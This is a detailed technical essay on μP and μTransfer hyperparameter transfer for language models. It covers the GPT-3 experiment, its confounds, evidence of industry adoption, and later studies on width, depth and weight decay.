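The GPT-3 target had 32 layers and a width of 4,096. For the proxy, the researchers reduced the width to 256, which left about 40 million parameters, 168 times fewer than in the target. They then sampled six settings at random:

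- the learning rate, from 0.0001 to 0.1;
- the scale of the initial weights, from a tenth of the default to ten times the default;
- a multiplier on the embeddings and another on the vectors that encode relative position, each from 0.1 to 10;
- a "temperature" for the attention layers and another for the output, each from 0.25 to 4, which controls how strongly the network favours its highest-scoring options.

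The researchers planned to train the target model on 300 billion tokens. They suspected that much shorter trials would lead them to the same settings, and tested this by running the search at two trial lengths.

| Tokens per trial | Trials | Completed | Diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 350 | 286 | 64 (18%) |
| 16 billion | 117 | 80 | 37 (32%) |
| Total | 467 | 366 | 101 (22%) |

The two searches agreed well. Learning rate and initialization scale had the largest effect, and the researchers set them to 0.006 and 2.5. Larger embedding multipliers seemed to work better, so they chose 10, the top of the range, though the best value may lie beyond it. The other three settings made little difference and stayed at their default of 1. In early runs on the proxy, a learning rate that falls in a straight line had also worked better than one that follows a cosine curve, GPT-3's default, so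 the researchers used it for the target too.

Microsoft's blog post describes the procedure as copying the best combination to the large model. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers instead looked at the pattern across the runs and picked values that fitted it. That is sensible when results are noisy, but it means the outcome depended partly on human judgement.

Under μP, the learning rate for the hidden layers is inversely proportional to width, so the 0.006 cannot be compared directly with the 0.00012 that OpenAI had used for the published model of this size. If the proxy's width served as the base width, the target's hidden layers trained at 0.006/16, or 0.000375, about three times the published rate.

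### The 7% figure

Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the tuning cost as a share of the final run is

40 million × (4 billion × 350 + 16 billion × 117) / (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 0.065,

which *Tensor Programs V* rounds to 7%. The trials covered 3.27 trillion tokens if they all ran to the end, nearly eleven times as many as the final run. The same search at full width would have cost as much as eleven pretraining runs.

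More than half of the tuning compute went to the 16-billion-token trials, which mainly confirmed the results of the shorter ones. The 350 short trials alone used 2.8% as much compute as the final run.

The estimate is rough. It may be too high because it counts diverged trials at their full length. If they had used no compute, the total would be 4.8%. It may be too low because it omits the token comparisons in attention, which take up a larger share of the work in a narrow network. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" gives a fuller formula that includes them. With that formula and GPT-3's context length of 2,048 tokens, the tuning compute comes to about 9%. None of these figures includes the failed first attempts to train the target model.

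### Results

The researchers compared their model with the 6.7-billion-parameter model from the original GPT-3 paper, which was the same size, and with a re-run of that model. They trained the re-run from scratch with the original settings because OpenAI's code had changed in the meantime. They also compared their model with the published 13-billion-parameter model. In the table, "zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no worked examples, "one-shot" means one, and "few-shot" means several. Higher is better except for loss and for perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

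| Test | μTransfer, 6.7B | Re-run, 6.7B | Published, 6.7B | Published, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 1.98 | 2.03 | – | – |
| Penn Treebank, perplexity | 11.4 | 13.0 | – | – |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 72.0 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 70.9 |
| TriviaQA, few-shot | 55.5 | 49.9 | 51.6 | 57.5 |
| English to Romanian, zero-shot | 18.1 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| English to Romanian, few-shot | 22.0 | 18.8 | 19.6 | 21.8 |
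| LAMBADA, zero-shot | 73.5 | 70.8 | 70.3 | 72.5 |
| LAMBADA, few-shot | 74.7 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 81.3 |
| DROP, one-shot | 23.3 | 25.7 | 27.3 | 29.2 |

A loss lower by 0.05 means the model gave the correct next token about 5% more probability on (geometric) average. The μTransfer model also did better in most of the 96 comparisons in the full results, which cover 32 tasks in three versions each. It beat the published model of its size in 83, lost in 9 and tied in 4. Against the re-run, it won 83, lost 11 and tied 2.

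The μTransfer model's clearest loss to the published model was on LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage. It led by about 3 points with no examples in the prompt but trailed by more than 4 with several. It also did worse on one-shot DROP, a reading test that requires some arithmetic. Some of its other losses are probably noise. On CB, a test of whether one statement follows from another, it scored 21.4% zero-shot against the published model's 28.6%, but the test has only 56 questions, so the gap is four answers.

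Against the 13-billion-parameter model, the smaller model won 58 comparisons, lost 36 and tied 2. The paper's description of the two as "comparable" is fair, but the result depends on how the prompt was written. With no examples in the prompt, the smaller model won 22 comparisons to 9, helped by large leads in all six translation tasks. With several examples, it lost 17 to 15. A Microsoft Research speaker appropriately qualified the claim in the abstract of a talk at the Broad Institute, describing performance as comparable to the larger model's "with some asterisks".

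The researchers saw the benefit as better-tuned large models for the same money. In a short broader-impact statement, the conference version of *Tensor Programs V* lists higher "performance per cost" among the consequences and adds, "We do not foresee any direct negative societal impact."

### Differences other than tuning

The μTransfer model differed from its baselines in more than its tuned settings. The most awkward difference came from a mistake in how the re-run baseline represented the order of tokens. With absolute attention, each position in the text has its own learned vector, while relative attention uses the distance between two tokens. The μTransfer model used relative attention and the published GPT-3 models used absolute attention. The re-run was supposed to use relative attention too, which would have removed the difference, but after finishing all the experiments the researchers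 discovered that it had used absolute attention. The 2022 version of *Tensor Programs V* reports this in its main text, but the main text of the conference version does not mention it. Relative attention may have produced part of the improvement, and no run in the paper separates its effect from that of the tuned settings.

The two models also differed in numerical precision. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with 16-bit numbers (FP16), which take less memory and time than 32-bit ones (FP32). The μTransfer model diverged repeatedly when the team first tried to train it in FP16. They traced the problem to values in the backward pass that were too small for FP16 to represent, and switched to FP32, where training finished without diverging. They did not have the resources to repeat the baseline in FP32.

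The researchers suspected that the transferred settings were more aggressive than the original ones. They suggested that μTransfer had found a good region of settings that people normally miss because they adjust their settings to suit the precision. That may be right, but it makes the result less convenient in practice, because the search had not revealed that the copied settings would fail at the precision planned for the target, and the Nvidia V100 chips used for these experiments are several times slower in 32-bit arithmetic. A later scheme, *u-μP*, combines μP with a method for making models easy to train in low precision.

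The learning-rate schedule is a less serious problem. The μTransfer model's learning rate fell linearly to zero, while the published model's followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of its starting value. The team had selected the linear schedule on the proxy, so it is arguably part of what μTransfer contributed, although a developer could have adopted it without μP. The re-run's rate also fell to zero, and the re-run ended slightly worse than the published model. The researchers thought the re-run had learned little in the last phase, when its rate was close to zero, so it was a somewhat weak baseline. The μTransfer model appeared to be behind the re-run in the middle of training and pulled ahead only once its own learning rate had fully decayed.

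Each model was also trained only once. Runs with different random seeds end with different losses, and the test did not measure how much they vary at this size. A gap of 0.05 together with wins in most of the 96 comparisons is unlikely to be luck, but the smaller differences between tasks are weak evidence.

The missing runs matter more than any of these differences for judging whether the theory was useful. The researchers didn't try copying settings under standard parametrization (SP) on GPT-3, though they had done so for translation and BERT. They also didn't use the same 7% to tune a proxy under SP and then lower the target's learning rate by a rule of thumb. The test compared a model whose settings came from 467 trials with one whose settings OpenAI had chosen after an unknown amount of tuning, so some of the gain may come from the tuning itself. The copied settings were evidently good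 for a model of 6.7 billion parameters, but the researchers didn't try nearby settings at full size, so the test doesn't show how close the copied ones were to the best.

Even with these reservations, developers had reason to care about the result. A search on a model 168 times smaller, at less than a tenth of the cost of the final run, found settings that worked on a large language model on the first try, apart from the change in precision. The resulting model was at least as good as one with settings chosen by OpenAI's engineers.

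### What transfers and what does not

*Tensor Programs V* sorts hyperparameters into those a developer can copy, those a developer should set separately, and those that define the dimensions of scale across which copying works.

| Group | Examples | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Can be copied | learning rate and its schedule, momentum, initialization scale, multipliers on layers | theory for changes in width, and experiments |
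| Should be set separately | dropout, weight decay | experiments, and the argument that the right amount depends on the data |
| Copying works across | width | theory and experiments |
| Copying works across | depth, batch size, length of the text passages, training length | experiments on Transformers only |

Dropout switches off random units during training and, like weight decay, counters memorization. The paper also warns that μTransfer may not be enough for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a small dataset, because μP does not account for dataset size. The researchers picked the fine-tuning settings for the BERT experiments by hand.

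The evidence for dimensions other than width comes mostly from small Transformers trained on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researchers varied one setting at a time and averaged the results over five random seeds. They derived rough minimum sizes for a proxy: a width of 256, 4 layers, batches of 32 passages, passages of 128 tokens and 5,000 training steps. Above these sizes, the best values still shifted slightly, but usually with little effect on the loss. The tests across batch size held the number of steps constant, so larger batches also meant more data, and the tests did not cover the case of a developer who wants to process a fixed amount of data in larger batches.

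Settings transferred least reliably across depth. The best initialization scale did not carry over well from shallow to deep networks, though holding it constant and tuning the other settings worked in practice. Copying settings across depth was also unreliable in Transformers that normalize the signal after each block instead of before it. Both translation models were of this type, and the researchers changed only their width.

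A proxy can also be wide enough overall but have attention heads that are too small. Transformers split their attention layers into several heads, and each head compares tokens using short vectors. If a developer shrinks these vectors along with everything else, the results of the search become very noisy. The paper recommends keeping at least 32 entries per vector even in a narrow proxy. The theory allows this, and it rarely slows training much.

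The GPT-3 test covered only part of this list. Proxy and target had the same depth, so the test provides no evidence about copying settings across depth. Training length did differ, rising from 4 or 16 billion tokens in the trials to 300 billion in the final run, a factor of 75 or 19. If the trials used the 2-million-token batches of the published 6.7-billion-parameter model, the shorter ones lasted about 2,000 steps, fewer than the paper's minimum of 5,000, and the final run lasted about 150,000. The close agreement between the two trial lengths gave the team some reason to trust the settings over a much longer run, but they had no theory to support that extrapolation.

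## Which companies use it, and how good is the evidence?

Microsoft and the chip maker Cerebras have published accounts of training language models with μP, and a few other developers have reported using it. The well-documented models are small by today's standards, mostly under 10 billion parameters. For OpenAI and xAI, which build some of the largest models, the public evidence is an unexplained entry in a list of references and some numbers in configuration files.

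An outsider can check some claims of use much better than others. Four grades are enough to sort them:

- Settings published: the developer's report gives the rule and the transferred values, so another team could repeat the work.
- Method named: the developer's report says that it used μP, but not with which values.
- Code fits: released code or configuration files contain numbers that μP would explain, though something else might explain them too.
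- Indirect: the only signs are an entry in a bibliography, or a member of staff who worked on μP elsewhere.

### Microsoft

Microsoft released its μP software, mup, for free, and evidence that it also used μP for its own models came in April 2024 with the Phi-3 family of language models. According to *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), the team tuned phi-3-small's hyperparameters on a small proxy model under μP, then transferred them to the full 7-billion-parameter model. The report doesn't mention μP in its descriptions of the other two original models, phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and phi-3-medium (14 billion).

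Microsoft trained phi-3-small on 4.8 trillion tokens, 16 times as many as in the GPT-3 test. By the 6 × N × D rule, the run took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, almost two-thirds of the compute that OpenAI used for the largest GPT-3 model.

The report describes the method in one sentence and doesn't give the size of the proxy or the learning rate. Some of the missing information is in the model's configuration file on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. The file turns on μP scaling and sets a width multiplier of 8, an embedding multiplier of 10 and an attention multiplier of 1. The model's width is 4,096, so the base width must have been 512. The embedding multiplier is the same as in the GPT-3 test. Together, the report and the file leave no reasonable doubt that Microsoft used μP here, but another team would still need the learning rate to repeat the work.

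The Phi-3 results give no usable estimate of how much μP helped. The report credits μP, along with a new activation function, with better performance and stability, but describes no comparison run without it. The Phi-3 team noticed that several benchmark scores rose much less between 7 and 14 billion parameters than between 3.8 and 7 billion. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the three models scored 68.8, 75.7 and 78.0, from smallest to largest. The team suspected that its mixture of training data didn't suit the largest model. Careful tuning of phi-3-small could also have produced this pattern, but that model had a different tokenizer, a different attention design and more multilingual data. On one set of mathematics problems, it scored 34.6, below the 41.3 of the smaller phi-3-mini.

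A year later, another Microsoft team, working with Stanford, used μP for research but not on a later, larger model. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) introduces SambaY, a design that replaces part of the attention in a Transformer with operations that need less compute. An architecture can look bad because its hyperparameters don't suit it, so the team wanted a scaling rule that would allow a fair comparison between designs. Its rule, μP++, combines μP with a rule for depth and turns off weight decay for embeddings and other parameters that aren't full-sized matrices.

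Under μP++ the learning rate depends on the batch size B and the depth d:

learning rate = 0.0004 × √(B/B₀) × √(d₀/d),

with a base batch B₀ of about 2 million tokens and a base depth d₀ of 16 layers. For the weight matrices, the rate also falls in proportion to 1/width, as in ordinary μP. The researchers trained models with up to 3.4 billion parameters on up to 342 billion tokens. They then fitted a curve to the losses and estimated the level at which the loss would settle with unlimited compute. That level was lower under μP++ than under standard parametrization (SP). The estimate deserves caution, because they fitted three unknowns to models of five sizes, and a curve with that much freedom can match the data closely and still extrapolate badly.

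The researchers had evidence in favour of μP++, their own version of μP, but they went back to SP for their largest model and most expensive run, Phi4-mini-Flash, citing "resource constraints at the time of scaling study". The model has 3.8 billion parameters, and Microsoft trained it on 5 trillion tokens, using about a thousand A100 chips for 14 days. The loss diverged severely, and the team recovered by adding dropout to the attention layers and by label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly less certain of the correct answer. Nobody knows whether μP++ would have prevented the divergence, and the researchers described the training setup as far from optimal.

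### Cerebras

Cerebras sells wafer-sized processors for training AI models, so its research papers also serve as advertising, but they contain the fullest public record of μP in use. *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) describes seven models similar to GPT-3, with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, trained under SP. As the models grew, the team found it hard to predict good hyperparameters, and the losses scattered around the expected curve. The team therefore retrained the five smaller models under μP, but not the two largest, which have 6.7 and 13 billion parameters.

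For the μP models, they tried 200 random combinations of settings on a 40-million-parameter proxy with a width of 256, training each for 600 million tokens. Together the trials took about 3% as much compute as training the largest of the five models. They chose a base learning rate of 0.006, a standard deviation of 0.08 for the initial weights and an embedding multiplier of 10. The learning rate and embedding multiplier are identical to those that *Tensor Programs V* reports for GPT-3. The two teams used different code and data, so the match is reassuring about the search procedure.

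The table gives the loss on test text for each pair of models. It also compares SP's learning rate with the rate for hidden layers under μP, which follows from the base rate of 0.006 at width 256.

| Parameters | Loss, SP | Loss, μP | Change | Learning rate, SP | Hidden-layer rate, μP | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111M | 2.608 | 2.588 | −0.8% | 0.0006 | 0.0020 | 3.3 |
| 256M | 2.349 | 2.359 | +0.4% | 0.0006 | 0.0014 | 2.4 |
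| 590M | 2.181 | 2.155 | −1.2% | 0.0002 | 0.0010 | 5.0 |
| 1.3B | 1.997 | 1.984 | −0.7% | 0.0002 | 0.00075 | 3.8 |
| 2.7B | 1.834 | 1.846 | +0.7% | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 3.0 |

μP did better in three of the five pairs and worse in two, including the largest. Dey and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.43%, but they measured it against a curve fitted to the SP models. Averaging the five direct comparisons gives 0.3%. They also state that repeating a run with different random seeds changes the loss by around 0.35% (one standard deviation). If that holds at every size, the average of five paired differences has a standard error of about 0.2%, so the improvement is only about one and a half times the noise. On seven common-sense tasks, the μP models scored 1.7% higher on average in relative terms, with no gain at 2.7 billion parameters.

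μP beat SP in the three pairs where its hidden-layer learning rate was more than three times SP's, and lost in the two where the ratio was smaller. Cerebras had taken the SP learning rates from earlier work, without a search like the one for μP. Most of those rates were probably too low, with μP helping most where they were furthest off. Five pairs are too few to be sure, but if this explanation is right, the experiment shows the value of tuning on a small model, which takes little compute, more than any advantage of μP at equally good settings. Dey and colleagues attribute the result for the largest pair to what they think were lucky SP settings, which is compatible with this explanation.

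Another flaw in the comparison is that the models used different learning-rate schedules. Dey and colleagues' list of settings gives a cosine schedule for the SP models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and a linear one for all the μP models, although they write that the μP features were the only changes to the models. They had found that linear schedules tend to work better, so part of the gain at 1.3 billion parameters may come from the schedule.

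They made a stronger claim about predictability. The SP losses deviated from the fitted curve by 0.66% (again one standard deviation), and the μP losses by only 0.04%. μP plausibly makes the losses more regular, since the SP learning rate drops abruptly to a third between 256 and 590 million parameters while the μP rates fall smoothly. But 0.04% is about a ninth of the variation Cerebras measured between random seeds. Some of that regularity must be luck, unless the five runs shared much of their randomness. A repeat of the experiment would probably show a smaller difference in scatter between SP and μP.

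Cerebras used the method again for a later model with 3 billion parameters. *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023) describes another random search on a 40-million-parameter proxy, with larger batches than before. The team had concluded that learning rates transfer poorly if the proxy's batches are below the critical batch size, the point beyond which larger batches bring little benefit per step. The new search gave a base learning rate of 0.012, an initial standard deviation of 0.073, an embedding multiplier of 14.6 and an output multiplier of 2.22. The base learning rate was twice that of Cerebras-GPT, and the embedding multiplier was above 10, the highest value tried in the GPT-3 test.

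In a trial on a 111-million-parameter model, the paper reports a loss 5.36% below its baseline, or the same loss with 2.86 times less compute. The baseline seems to have used μP as well, with older settings, so the result is evidence about the recipe and its tuning, not about the difference between μP and SP.

### Tools and guides

By 2024 Cerebras was trying to persuade others to adopt μP. *The Practitioner’s Guide to the Maximal Update Parameterization* (2024), which Cerebras wrote with EleutherAI, opens by acknowledging that adoption "has been limited", and attributes this to the difficulty of the mathematics and the implementation. Research groups often build on large codebases such as Megatron-LM or DeepSpeed, and Microsoft's package is hard to fit into them. Cerebras found it simpler to change the relevant lines of its own code by hand, and the guide lists those changes for a typical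 Transformer.

The two organizations also published a version of nanoGPT, a small and widely copied program for training language models, with μP built in. It includes the coordinate check, which tests whether activations grow with width over the first few training steps. The guide shows why checking only at initialization isn't enough. With a partial correction to the output layer, the activations started at the right size, but the outputs then grew with width during training, which only the full correction prevented.

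A second test compares the best learning rate at several widths. Its smallest version trains two-layer models on a million tokens of Shakespeare and can run overnight on an Apple laptop chip, so a student can check the basic claim of μTransfer without a cluster.

For a real search, the guide recommends a proxy of width 256 with roughly the depth of the target, and 20 training tokens per parameter. It also recommends retuning after any change to the architecture, the vocabulary or the learning-rate schedule. A laboratory that often changes its designs saves less, since each new design needs a new search, though each search still takes little compute compared with the final run.

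Cerebras has also built μP into its commercial tools. Its guide, *Configure μP for GPT-Style Models*, documents options for the base width, attention scaling and output scaling, with separate learning-rate adjustments for different groups of layers. The guide reports that Cerebras has seldom seen unstable training since it adopted μP, but it labels this as anecdotal and gives no count of runs before and after the change.

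### xAI

xAI released the weights of Grok-1, a model with 314 billion parameters, in March 2024. It said little about how it had made them. Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, quotes an announcement that mentions a custom training stack and the date of training, October 2023. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok-1* points out that the developers of the open models Pythia, BLOOM and OLMo had published their training code and data as well, which xAI had not. xAI's own page for the model gives instructions for downloading and running it. The company does not appear to have made a formal statement on whether it used μP.

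The code for running the model contains a clue. A third party's adaptation on Hugging Face multiplies the signal by fixed constants at three points in the network, and vLLM, a software library for running language models, has the same three constants as its defaults for Grok-1. A copy of the Grok-2 configuration on Hugging Face has two corresponding values. All of them can be written as simple expressions:

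| | Grok-1 | Grok-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 6,144 | 8,192 |
| Embedding multiplier | 78.38 = √6,144 | 90.51 = √8,192 |
| Output multiplier | 0.577 = √(2,048/6,144) | 0.5 = √(2,048/8,192) |
| Attention multiplier | 0.0884 = 1/√128 | – |

In Yang and Hu's original version of μP, the input weights have a multiplier of √n and the output weights have a multiplier of 1/√n, where n is the width. SP has neither multiplier. Grok's embedding multiplier is exactly √n, and its output multiplier is proportional to 1/√n if xAI used a base width of 2,048. That base width is inferred from the arithmetic. Some base width can always be found to fit one model, but two models of different widths imply the same one, and it is a power of two (2¹¹), which makes coincidence less likely.

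Parts of the pattern have other possible explanations. Developers have multiplied embeddings by √n since the first Transformer in 2017, so the embedding multiplier alone is weak evidence. The attention multiplier is the usual scaling for vectors with 128 entries, but it is also compatible with μP because both Grok models use vectors of that size. The output multiplier is therefore the most informative of the three.

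Even the output multiplier can't show whether Grok uses μP, because μP also sets learning rates, which code for running a finished model doesn't include. With Adam, Grok's multipliers would give μP if xAI used a learning rate proportional to 1/n for the hidden layers and one proportional to 1/√n for the embedding and output weights, with matching initial weights. The same multipliers would give a different parametrization if all layers shared a single learning rate.

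Greg Yang, who invented μP, had joined xAI by 2023, the year it trained Grok-1, and the model's constants follow the pattern in his 2020 paper with Hu. It's more likely than not that xAI used some form of μP for these models, but the evidence doesn't show how closely it followed the published rules or whether it tuned on a small proxy model.

xAI would also have needed rules that μP's inventors had not supplied in 2022. Grok-1 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the network's parts, in this case about a quarter of the weights. Even in January 2026, *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes the use of μTransfer on such models as experimental.

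### OpenAI and the problem of silence

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 lists *Tensor Programs V* in its references but never directly cites it in the text. OpenAI may have removed a passage describing the use of μP from an earlier draft, or it may equally have listed the paper as general background. The reference shows only that someone involved in the report knew of the work, which was already clear because OpenAI staff had taken part in the GPT-3 test.

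Their involvement is arguably better evidence than the reference. A year before it published the GPT-4 report, OpenAI had a successful μP result on a model of its own design and people who knew how to repeat it, so it would be surprising if nobody had considered μP for the next model. The company may still not have used it, because the GPT-3 test had run into trouble with numerical precision, and OpenAI could have preferred to fit a formula to its own small runs. Microsoft trained Phi4-mini-Flash under SP even though its researchers knew μP, so a company's practice can't be safely inferred from what its researchers know.

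Other closed laboratories have left even less public evidence of using μP. Their silence doesn't show whether they use it, because a laboratory that had cut its tuning costs with μP would have a commercial reason to keep quiet, and one that had tried and rejected it would have little reason to say so.

A closed laboratory's silence about μP is only weak evidence that it doesn't use the method. Suppose an observer initially puts the chance of use at 50%, and a closed laboratory using μP would say so 5% of the time. Silence should then lower the observer's estimate to 0.95/(0.95 + 1), or about 49%. For a developer that publishes its full training recipe and would mention μP 90% of the time if it used it, silence should lower the estimate from 50% to 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 9%. These percentages are invented, but silence is weaker evidence whenever a developer is less likely to disclose its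 use of μP.

The public record is therefore biased towards developers who publish their methods, and they tend to train smaller models. A lack of documented μP models above a certain size mostly reflects who publishes, so it doesn't show that the method stops working at that size.

### How far it has spread

The table brings the cases together with the GPT-3 test. It isn't a complete list of users.

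| Developer | Model | Size | What is stated or visible | Grade | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | GPT-3 test model | 6.7B | proxy, search and transferred values | settings published | 2022 |
| Cerebras | Cerebras-GPT, μP versions | 111M–2.7B | proxy, search and transferred values | settings published | 2023 |
| Cerebras | BTLM-3B-8K | 3B | proxy and transferred values | settings published | 2023 |
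| OpenAI | GPT-4 | undisclosed | *Tensor Programs V* among the references | indirect | 2023 |
| xAI | Grok-1 and Grok-2 | 314B (Grok-1) | multipliers that fit μP | code fits | 2024 (Grok-1) |
| Microsoft | phi-3-small | 7B | use of μP, and multipliers in the configuration file | method named, code fits | 2024 |
| YuLan-Mini team | YuLan-Mini | 50M (proxy) | use of μP with rules for width and depth | method named | 2024 |
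| Microsoft | SambaY research models | up to 3.4B | full rule and base values of μP++ | settings published, for a variant | 2025 |

YuLan-Mini is an open language model whose developers adopted μP because training was unstable. They had chosen a training configuration on a proxy with 50 million parameters, but training was still unstable when they moved that configuration to the full-sized model. They then applied μP and searched for a learning rate and batch size on the proxy. *YuLan-Mini* (2024) also names the language models MiniCPM and Cerebras-GPT as typical users of μP, and says that both teams found the best learning rate to be quite stable as their models grew. The Cerebras-GPT results only partly support this claim. Dey and colleagues used the same base learning rate at every size, but they describe searching for it only on the proxy, so their results show that the rate worked on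 larger models but not whether it was the best one.

Developers also use the name μP for different rules. phi-3-small and the Cerebras models used the original μP, which scales by width, while YuLan-Mini and SambaY added scaling by depth. These versions, like u-μP, derive from Yang and Hu's theory, so it makes sense to count them as uses of it. A developer that trains a series of small models and fits a curve to their best learning rates is also transferring hyperparameters, but without μP. If a laboratory says it tunes on small models and extrapolates, it could be using either method, so the statement shouldn't count as evidence of μP unless the laboratory also gives the rule.

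Published summaries disagree about how common μP has become. Eight months after the guide called adoption limited, *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025), which applies the method to diffusion models, said that language-model developers had "widely adopted" it. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* refers to its extensive use in dense models, the ordinary kind in which every weight processes every token. Both claims have thin support, since the first paper cites seven works, including *Tensor Programs V* itself, and the second cites only one. The two papers show that researchers now regard μP as a standard option, but not that most developers train with it.

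*GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes from researchers at several universities, Cerebras and the Institute of Foundation Models at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. It says that developers have used μP to train models of up to at least 13 billion parameters. It cites three works for this, but one of them, *Cerebras-GPT*, used SP for its 13-billion-parameter model, so the figure presumably comes from one of the other two. The paper also notes that many architectures in commercial use still have no established μP rules.

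Chickering and colleagues' main example is grouped-query attention, which saves memory by comparing several query vectors with the same key vector. Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 all use it. They kept model size fixed and changed the number of queries per key. Under the original μP rules, the best learning rate shifted, even though the implementation had passed the coordinate check. A developer could therefore follow the recommended test and still copy a bad learning rate.

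This seems to conflict with phi-3-small, which combined μP with grouped-query attention two years earlier, but the two are compatible. In the corrected rule, the learning rate for keys and values is proportional to

(1 + √r)/(2n),

where r is the number of queries per key and n is the width. If the proxy and the target have the same r, the extra factor is the same in both, and the original rule scales the learning rate correctly. Phi-3-small has four queries per key, which makes the factor 1.5. The rates for keys and values would have been wrong by that factor only if Microsoft had tuned on a proxy with ordinary attention, where r is 1. The missing theory was therefore a manageable problem for a team that kept its proxy similar to its target, though before 2026 such a team had no derivation to tell it that this was necessary.

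## Does the transfer hold in larger, deeper and longer training runs?

Nobody swept the learning rate at full size in the GPT-3 test, but later studies have done so for models of up to 10 billion parameters. When only the width changes, the rate copied from a small model is usually close to the best, if the developer handles weight decay and normalization correctly. Changes in depth need another rule, and for longer training developers still fit a trend to their own small runs.

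### Width

In *An Empirical Study of µP Learning Rate Transfer*, Lingle (2024) repeated the learning-rate search at every model size. The models were 12-layer Transformers with widths of 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192, and had between 2 million and 10 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. Each trained on about 190 billion tokens. Of the three base learning rates tested, 1/64 was the best at all four widths.

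That grid was coarse, with neighbouring values differing by a factor of four. When Lingle tested the values in between, the best learning rate was 1/64 for the two smaller models and 1/32 for the two larger ones. This drift had little effect on the largest model, which was roughly 4,000 times the size of the proxy. With the smallest model's best learning rate, it reached a loss of 2.167 instead of 2.161, a difference of about 0.3%.

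Lingle also trained 24-layer models with up to 1.2 billion parameters on 33 billion tokens and changed one feature at a time. The table shows the result of copying the best learning rate from width 128 to width 2,048. The last row uses a finer grid, and its models differ from the baseline in several features.

| Variant | Best rate, width 128 | Best rate, width 2,048 | Loss with copied rate | Best loss |
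|---|---|---|---|---|
| μP baseline | 1/64 | 1/64 | 2.511 | 2.511 |
| Trainable gains in normalization | 1/16 | 1/256 | 2.605 | 2.553 |
| Standard attention scaling | 1/256 | 1/64 | 2.555 | 2.525 |
| Standard weight decay of 0.1 | 1/256 | 1/64 | 2.535 | 2.502 |
| Lion optimizer | 1/1,024 | 1/256 | 2.519 | 2.511 |
| Standard parametrization (SP) | 1/64 | 1/4,096 | 7.247 | 2.574 |

When transfer failed under μP, the loss rose by at most 2%, while copying the learning rate under SP ruined the run. Transfer worked in most of the other variants, including two newer nonlinear functions and a cosine learning-rate schedule.

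The gains in the second row are trainable numbers that rescale each entry of the signal after normalization. Removing them restored transfer and improved the largest model. The failure with Lion, an alternative to Adam, disappeared when Lingle averaged the narrowest model's results over three random seeds, so it was probably noise.

Lingle's attention vectors had 128 entries at every model width, so in theory the two attention scalings differ only by a constant and both should allow transfer. In the experiments, the standard scaling allowed transfer only after Lingle switched the narrow model from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic and averaged over three seeds.

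*u-μP* cites the same study as evidence that μP fails to transfer learning rates in language models, a harsher conclusion than Lingle's own. The two disagree mainly about which setup is normal. *u-μP* also found that the best learning rate drifted with width in a setup with trainable gains and standard weight decay, both common in models like Meta's Llama. It reproduced the strong transfer of one language-model experiment in *Tensor Programs V*, but only under that experiment's unusual conditions of a constant learning rate and many passes over a small dataset. The models overfitted so badly that the loss on new text was unusable, and transfer looked better than it would in ordinary training. Removing the gains and changing how weight decay was applied restored transfer in the Llama setup.

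### Weight decay

AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay coefficient. Under μP, the hidden layers' learning rate is inversely proportional to the network's width, so decay gets weaker as the network gets wider. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1 at width 256, the weights shrink by 0.1% per step, and decay takes about 1,000 steps to have a large effect. At width 8,192, it takes about 32,000 steps.

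Independent weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − λ instead, with a suitably smaller λ, so μP's scaling of the learning rate doesn't affect the decay. A developer can get the same result in AdamW by raising λ in proportion to the width. Chickering and colleagues derive this rule from the spectral condition by requiring the weight changes from decay and from gradient updates to scale in the same way. If λ grows more slowly than the width, decay has little effect in wide networks, and if it grows faster, decay overwhelms what the network learns from the data.

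*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) makes the stronger claim that independent decay is a central mechanism of transfer, not just a helpful addition. In its experiments on Llama-type networks, with up to a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the learning rate transferred well with independent decay and poorly with standard decay. Transfer without any decay was in between.

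A short calculation suggests why decay could matter so much. Adam's updates to a weight matrix W have a roughly constant length ηu. If successive updates point in unrelated directions, the length of W settles where the shrinkage from decay, 2ηλ‖W‖², balances the growth from updates, η²u². Each update then changes the weights by a relative amount of

ηu/‖W‖ = √(2ηλ).

Once weight decay has erased most of the initial weights, their size no longer affects the relative change in the weights at each step. Under μP with standard decay, this relative change falls like 1/√n as the width n grows, while independent decay keeps it the same at every width. μP was meant to make it fall like 1/√n because the updates line up with the signals and the random initial weights do not. But by this stage the matrix consists mostly of accumulated updates, so that reason no longer applies. If this is right, μP sets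 the correct update size early in training and independent decay corrects it later.

Lingle's baseline used no weight decay, and its best learning rate still transferred over 125,000 steps. This is some evidence against calling decay central, although the grid of learning rates was too coarse to reveal a small drift. Lingle also tried independent decay, and the best combination of decay and learning rate was the same at all three widths. But with ten times as much decay, the best learning rate fell from 1/16 at width 128 to 1/64 at width 512, so whether the learning rate transfers can depend on the decay a developer chooses.

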